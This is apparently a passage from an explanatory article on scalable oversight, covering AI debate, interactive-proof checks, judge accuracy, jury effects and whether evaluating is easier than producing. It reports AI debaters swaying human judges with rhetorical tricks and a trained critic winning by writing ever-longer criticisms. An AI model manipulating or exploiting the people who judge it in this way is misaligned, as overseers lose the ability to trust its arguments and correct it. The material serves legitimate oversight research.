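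In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask when this works with a human verifier, who makes mistakes and gets tired. In their scheme, the person accepts a claim once passed checks have supplied a set amount of evidence, and rejects it at the first failed check. A check counts only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim however the AI answers, so an answer that merely sounds convincing adds no evidence.

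Adding checks to a review stops more false claims but also rejects more true ones. Suppose a false claim passes each check half the time, while a true claim passes 97% of the time because the AI or the person occasionally makes a mistake. After five checks, about 3% of false claims and 86% of true ones get through. After 20 checks, about one false claim in a million gets through, but only 54% of true claims do.

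Random checks also work well only when an error makes many of the possible checks fail. In Freivalds' test, even a single wrong number in *C* makes half of the possible tests fail. One example in the paper where this condition isn't met is a conference schedule with a list of requirements for speakers and rooms. If the schedule violates one of 100 requirements, a randomly chosen check has a 1% chance of finding the violation. As with the altered chips, an organiser would need about 300 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it, and would do better to check all 100 requirements.

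Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI questioned another, with no human participants. The answers that survived questioning were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

### How well judges judge

All of these methods reduce a hard question to an easier one, but someone still has to answer the easier question correctly. In the oversight games, debate's success rate at a 400-point gap was barely better than guessing.

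The 2018 paper tested debate with a simple image classifier as the judge. The classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. Trials with written texts over the next few years gave conflicting results. Debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, so some of the benefit may have come from passing on evidence, which is easier than exposing a bad argument.

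In the 2025 study *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants first guessed, then questioned an OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always correct. The model's initial answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's initial answer. They answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where that answer was wrong, but the totals imply that they also rejected about 100 correct ones.

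Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but had no significant advantage overall. Reading both sides apparently made people less willing to trust the model, including when it was right.

Debaters can also exploit known weaknesses in human judgement. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged 68 AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated emphasis on an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. No single trick had a statistically significant effect.

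Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that had already swayed at least one AI judge. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. Debate is supposed to encourage opponents to do that, and a trained opponent might have done so. But a trained debater would probably also find better tricks.

Carro and colleagues found that human judges became more accurate after a debate, but not after one AI expert argued for a single answer, when accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Groups did better than individuals, and weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that several judges might correct one another's biases.

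Juries of AI models seem to benefit less. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small models was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Discussion can even make a group worse. In Carro and colleagues' panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong one. In diverse panels, minorities with the wrong answer gave way more often.

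The newer trials with AI judges suggest that a critic helps mainly by exposing wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs of models where debate helped, it cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. Removing the later rebuttals made no measurable difference, and most of the benefit came from a single objection, as in the debate where Bob shows one loophole.

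Training makes judges' weaknesses more serious, because models learn to exploit them. Kenton and colleagues first trained a critic without a word limit, and its criticisms became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, although they may also stop an honest critic from explaining a complicated flaw. With these limits, a model trained through debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key replaced the judge.

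A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. To test this, *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of correct and flawed solutions. Human experts checked the solutions and marked the errors. The table shows how often the best AI model and the human experts identified the actual error in flawed solutions.

| Material | Best AI model | Human experts |
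|---|---|---|
| Medical answers | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| Arguments about whether Python code is correct | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Arguments with the right verdict on the code but wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |
| Individual sentences about surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Individual sentences about Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% |

The large gap on medical answers comes from a single clinician, while a majority vote of three set the standard for surgery. The third row matters most for debate, because training may reward debaters for giving bad reasons for a correct verdict if neither people nor models can reliably spot them. But the experts disagreed with one another on this task, so some of the errors may be a matter of opinion. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

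### Is evaluating easier than producing?

Debate is one way to use an advantage that people may have over AI systems, namely that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, argued in a 2022 essay that this is usually true. A shopper can tell which of two smartphones is better without being able to build either. A scientist can review in hours a paper that took months to write. If this holds for AI research too, people can supervise systems that do work they could not do themselves.

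John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has argued that this often fails. One of his examples is the single-hose portable air conditioner, which blows hot air out of the window and so draws warm outside air in through gaps elsewhere in the building. Buyers feel cool air near the machine and give it high ratings. They could easily understand the problem, but they do not know to look for it.

There is good evidence that people can evaluate some answers they could not have produced. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider diagnoses that no single doctor could make. A cardiologist may still be able to say that the disease is not one of the heart. If each question has *K* options, experts rule out one wrong option at random, and an AI avoids the ruled-out option in a share *q* of cases, its accuracy is

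(*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2).

When experts rule out one of four options on each question, an AI that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time is right 85% of the time. Yin and colleagues can therefore measure its accuracy without knowing any of the correct answers. They need about 3.4 times as many questions as they would with an answer key, and the experts must be reliable within their own fields.

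In auditing, Leike is right about **confirming** a flaw when it comes with a certificate. A maintainer can run a crashing input, and the owner of an air conditioner can feel warm air coming under the door once someone mentions it. His claim is weaker when there is no such test, for example when a court has to decide whether a tax scheme is abusive.

Wentworth is right about *finding* flaws. Evaluating a new law or program means searching it for problems, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for may approve something with serious defects. Debate is meant to avoid this problem by having a rival search for flaws and the judge confirm what the rival shows. The judge then has the task Leike describes, but only if the rival finds the flaw and can point to it.

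He is also right, in general, about showing that no flaw remains. A good review is weak evidence if the reviewers could have missed what the air conditioner's buyers missed. The exception is a claim with a formal proof, because a small proof-checking kernel can check the proof no matter how hard it was to find.

When someone patches a flaw, anyone can rerun the old attack to see whether it still works. But the patch may have opened a new flaw, so the rival has to attack the patched version too.
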